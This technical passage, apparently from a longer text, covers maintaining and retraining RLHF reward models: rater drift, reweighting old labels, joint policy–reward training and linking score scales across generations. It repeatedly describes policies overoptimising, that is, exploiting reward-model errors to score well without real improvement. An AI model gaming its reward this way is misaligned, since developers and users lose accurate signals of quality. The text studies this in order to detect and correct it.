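A developer should keep a copy of the policy from before reward training and go back to it if overoptimisation occurs. This loses some useful learning, but switching to a better reward model doesn't reliably undo the damage.

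Retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model "performatively stable" if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and retraining on those labels would produce the same reward model. Known proofs that retraining converges to such a model require, among other things, that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Reinforcement learning can violate that condition, because a slight change in scores may give a very different answer the highest score.

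### Updating both models after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used far shorter rounds, updating a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every 64 labels. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, simulated the judges. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best method matched a policy trained the usual way on 200,000 labels of the starting model's answers.

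That tenfold saving came from using fresh labels and from choosing which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and 100 small networks predicted which of any two would win. The method then collected a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most. On a question about the sentiment of a comment, it would compare "positive" with "Neutral" and skip the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". Frequent updates without this selection also beat ordinary training, though by less. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extrapolate the fitted curves well beyond the data to get that figure.

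Earlier methods of this kind often collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating another, the two answers normally receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes harder towards the better answer than away from the worse one.

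These policies improved when training continued from their latest version, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policies did not. A likely reason is that the reward model changed after every batch, which gave the policy little time to exploit any one error, but differences in model size and training method may also explain the result. In both studies, a separate, fixed reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so neither shows how well retraining works when judges' standards drift or they miss flaws.

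### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues wanted to repair the reward model without any new labels. Their method, importance weighting, trains it again on the old pairs but gives more weight to the ones that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the labelled answers and $\pi_t$ is the current one. If the current policy is five times as likely to produce a pair, its label counts five times. With unlimited labels, this gives exactly the loss on the current policy's answers. The full formula also contains the probability of the judge's verdict, once above the line and once below, and these cancel only if the judges haven't changed. Importance weighting therefore can't correct for rater drift.

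Reweighting old labels also can't provide judgments that nobody made. In the earlier example of answer length, the raters behind the old labels either said that longer was better or disagreed, so no weighting of those labels would show that much longer answers are worse.

Trouble starts well before that extreme. Imagine 10,000 labelled pairs, of which three have a weight of 3,000 and the rest a weight of 0.1. A standard measure of how many equally weighted labels would be as informative is

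$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}\approx\frac{10{,}000^2}{27{,}000{,}000}\approx3.7.$$

The new reward model would depend almost entirely on three comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight but shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a maximum weight ten times as large takes roughly a hundred times as many labels.

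To avoid this problem, they flattened the weights in their language model experiments. They capped each weight at 10 by comparing the current policy with a mixture of the old and current ones, then raised it to the power 0.001. Since $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$, no label could count more than about 0.2% above normal. Labels on answers the policy had almost stopped writing could lose somewhat more weight, but the correction was still slight.

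The complete method nevertheless raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summariser from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But it also changed the KL penalty, which now held the policy near its latest version instead of its starting point. A single run of each variant shows how much that mattered:

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
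| Ordinary, with part of the training state reset | 60.0% |
| Original reward model, new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Reweighted reward model, new KL reference, two stages | 68.6% |
| Reweighted reward model, new KL reference, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone accounts for most of the two-stage gain. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the typical variation between runs, and the three-stage version trained for longer. These results are good evidence for moving the KL reference but weak evidence for reweighting. Two rounds of reward model retraining added less than two hours to a nine-hour run, so a developer could reasonably try the method while waiting for new labels.

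### Can the two models train each other?

Joint training also avoids new labels, but it uses the policy's new answers. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first train the policy on answers ranked by the reward model. They then assume, without a judge checking either answer, that the updated policy answers each prompt better than the previous policy did, and train the reward model on these pairs of answers.

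The method worked well over the two policy updates in the main experiment. With GPT-4 as an outside judge, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. With a fixed reward model, the win rate reached 47.2% after three updates. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, and all of that gain came from reasoning questions.

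The assumption behind the labels is reasonable early in training, when a newer policy is usually better. It fails once the policy starts to overoptimise, which is when the reward model most needs correcting. As safeguards, Shi and colleagues keep the version of the policy with the highest win rate over its predecessor, stop if that rate is below 60%, and discard pairs in which the older answer scores much higher. But the same reward model produces all of these win rates and scores. Meta's version 12 would have passed the 60% test on user traffic, although real users engaged with it less deeply. Joint training would then have led the next reward model to treat version 12's replies as an improvement.

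In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the reward model on its own scores. An added component predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. Answers that score clearly above this prediction become positive examples, those clearly below it become negative ones, and training moves the two groups further apart. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on an existing preference dataset instead raised it to 76.4%.

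The gain was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter policy (76.7%), and accuracy on PPE Preference, a test of agreement with people's choices, fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. The loop can also be fragile, since accuracy dropped to about 69% when Wang and colleagues replaced the learned prediction with the plain average of each group's scores. They didn't run a study with human judges.

Training a reward model on its own confident predictions can still help, because a model that is right about most clear cases may carry the pattern over to less clear ones. But this is a risky way to maintain calibration. Self-training that stretches a score difference from 1 point to 2 raises the predicted preference rate from 73% to 88%, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. The six benchmarks test only ranking, so they wouldn't detect this.

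### What stops both drifting together?

Nothing inside the joint training loop restores the reward scale. Suppose one population values short answers and another values long ones, and joint training starts with the same policy and reward model for both. Since neither population supplies any labels, training proceeds identically for both. The result must be wrong for at least one of them, even though the policy and reward model agree with each other throughout.

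Restarting from the original models limits how far errors build up. Shi and colleagues did this when they extended their experiment to a second round, though the earlier models still generated the training data. They warn that over-optimisation may occur if the updates continue indefinitely.

A real check has to come from outside the models being trained. The simplest is to keep some human labels in every round of reward model training and accept an update only if the shortfall is not growing on a fresh set of examples labelled by people or a trusted judge. A few hundred labels can catch a large error. Joint training can then help get more out of a small supply of labels, which seems more defensible than using it to replace them.

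### Linking an old reward model to a new one

Retraining produces a reward model with a new zero and a new unit. To link it to the old one, a developer has both score the same answers, but matching the raw scores can give nonsense because every prompt has its own offset. Consider these made-up scores:

| Prompt | Answer | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reference | 3 | 0 |
| Code | Candidate | 4 | 0.5 |
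| Poem | Reference | −1 | 6 |
| Poem | Candidate | 1 | 7 |

The code candidate scores higher than the poem candidate under the old model and much lower under the new one, so the two models seem to disagree. They don't. Each prompt needs its own reference answer $y_0(x)$, whose score we subtract from the others:

$$m(x,y)=r(x,y)-r\big(x,y_0(x)\big).$$

Measuring each candidate's margin over the reference answer cancels the prompt's offset. The candidates' margins are 1 and 2 under the old model and 0.5 and 1 under the new one, so $m_{\text{old}}=2\,m_{\text{new}}$. The link between the two scales needs a slope but no intercept, because the reference answer has a margin of zero in both models.

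As in mean/sigma linking, a developer could estimate the slope from the relative spread of the two sets of margins. A better method is to use preference labels to find, for each reward model, the multiplier that makes its margins best predict current judges' verdicts. If the old margins need multiplying by 0.8 and the new ones by 1.6, one new point again equals two old ones, and margins on both scales now correspond to preference rates. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they rescaled their proxy reward models to fit the gold model's preferences.

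The reference answers must never change. The prediction that Wang and colleagues subtract from each score can't serve as a reference for comparing scores from different years, because it changes with the current policy. If a prompt has only one reference answer, any error in that answer's score affects every margin on that prompt. Averaging the scores of several frozen answers reduces that error. If one old policy wrote all the references, the average margin measures how far a later policy has improved on it.

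### When the link fails, and when it isn't needed

If a new reward model weighs qualities differently from the old one, converting scores between them may require a separate slope for each subject. If the slope also differs between short and long answers within a subject, no conversion of scores is safe.

When linking the new reward model's scores to the old model's scale, the developer should fit the slope only to answers on which both models still predict the judges' verdicts. The developer replaced the old model because its scores on other answers were wrong, and a link fitted to those scores would reproduce the errors. Outside the range where both models are accurate, a linked score is only the new model's score expressed in the old units.

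Many tasks don't need a link between the old and new scales. When training a policy, offsets cancel, so only the unit of the scale matters. If one new point equals two old ones, halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$ keeps the reward equally strong relative to the penalty. To compare today's policy with last year's, it is usually better to score both policies' answers to the same prompts with the new reward model. A developer can do this in an afternoon if the old answers survive and the new model still scores them accurately. Meta's December reward model met the second condition on September's static chats.

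Reward models' scores need to be comparable when a developer keeps a fixed threshold, such as a minimum margin for releasing a model or selecting training data, or when several reward models score the same answer together. Wolf and colleagues tried rewarding the policy with the average of successive reward models' scores, and with the lowest of them. Offsets don't affect training on the average, though a model with larger units has more influence. But offsets can determine which model supplies the minimum. If one model scores two answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 104 and 102, the first model always supplies the minimum and the second has no effect. Subtracting each model's score for a reference answer from its other scores fixes this.

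### Extending the scale upward

As policies improve, more of their answers pass every test that once separated good answers from bad ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* reports that Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a science benchmark, but were more than 20 points apart on a harder successor.

The paper's method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, adds harder items to an existing scale. Nine reference models first attempt each item 40 times, and a Rasch model turns their pass rates into difficulties. The method keeps an item if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. These difficulties stay fixed while a new model attempts the items. If the new model passes nearly everything, a search program makes requests harder, such as by adding constraints on the answer, until the model passes about half the time. The nine reference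 models also attempt these new items, which places the items on the existing scale.

That last step works only if the new items overlap the reference models' abilities. The table shows how precisely 40 attempts by one reference model determine an item's difficulty:

| Item's difficulty above the model's ability (logits) | Pass rate | Expected passes in 40 attempts | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
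| 0 | 50% | 20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 12% | 4.8 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.7 | 1.19 |

An item whose difficulty is 4 logits above the best reference model's ability is clearly hard, but the data give little information about how hard. A developer should add items of intermediate difficulty and add stronger models to the panel as they appear. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks* also cites work by Habba and colleagues (2026) that uses fixed anchors to link entire new datasets to a scale. Any such link requires enough systems with results on both the old items and the new ones.

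Reward scales need the same kind of overlap. If a new policy's answers are 6 points better than the old references, judges would prefer them 99.8% of the time. Only one or two of 600 labels would favor the references, so the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the developer instead uses answers of intermediate quality to divide the gap into three steps of 2 points, and collects 200 labels for each, the combined standard error falls to about 0.4. This method still assumes that judges discriminate equally well at every step. If they miss flaws in the best answers, the top of the scale will be compressed, and the developer will need a better-equipped judge or a refined rubric before extending it.

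### One cycle for a new generation

Developers can combine these methods into a routine for each new policy. No team has published a test of the whole routine, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer has a new policy, an ageing reward model, and a new model judge to replace the old one.

The developer starts with an overlap set of 400 prompts, half about code and half asking for advice. Each prompt has a frozen reference answer, another old answer, and two answers from the new policy. These answers form three pairs per prompt: old against old, new against reference, and new against new. None of these pairs may be used in training. Both judges label all 1,200 pairs in both orders, for a total of 4,800 verdicts.

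The developer checks the 400 old pairs first, because they show whether the judges differ. The judges disagree on 10 of the 200 code pairs, no more than the old judge disagrees with itself on a repeat. They disagree on 40 of the 200 advice pairs, and the new judge prefers the shorter answer in 32 of those, when chance would give about 20. People then relabel the 40 disputed pairs and side with the old judge on 31. The developer rewrites the new judge's instructions and repeats the check on different old pairs, since the new instructions might fit only the first set. If people had sided with the new judge, the developer should have relabeled the old advice data and started a new scale for advice.

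The developer then checks the reward model. On the old pairs, its scores predict 72% agreement with the corrected judge, and the observed rate is 71%. On the new pairs, they also predict 72%, but the observed rate is 58%. The judge's standard is stable on old answers, so the reward model is probably out of date. The developer buys 20,000 labels on the new policy's answers and trains a new reward model on these and all the old labels.

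Both reward models then score the overlap set. The developer compares their scores only on the old answers, because the old model has failed on the new ones. One new point equals 1.5 old points for code and 1.45 for advice, which is close enough to use a single slope of 1.5. Dividing by this slope lowers the penalty coefficient from 0.3 to 0.2 and converts a release threshold of 0.9 old points above the reference to 0.6 new points. Policy training restarts from the copy saved before reward training and runs in short rounds, with a fresh probe after each.

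Finally, the developer checks whether any anchor prompts have leaked into the training data. The trained policy's answers beat the references on 75% of the overlap prompts, but on only 64% of 400 newly written prompts of the same kinds, with references from the same frozen policy. Before reward training, the policy's figures were 55% and 54%, so the new prompts aren't much harder. Some of the old prompts have probably leaked. The developer searches the training data for them and for close paraphrases, retires every anchor with a match, and replaces it with a new prompt. The current judge labels the replacements along with the remaining anchors, so that the next generation starts with an overlap already in place. The developer can then add the retired pairs to the reward model's training data.
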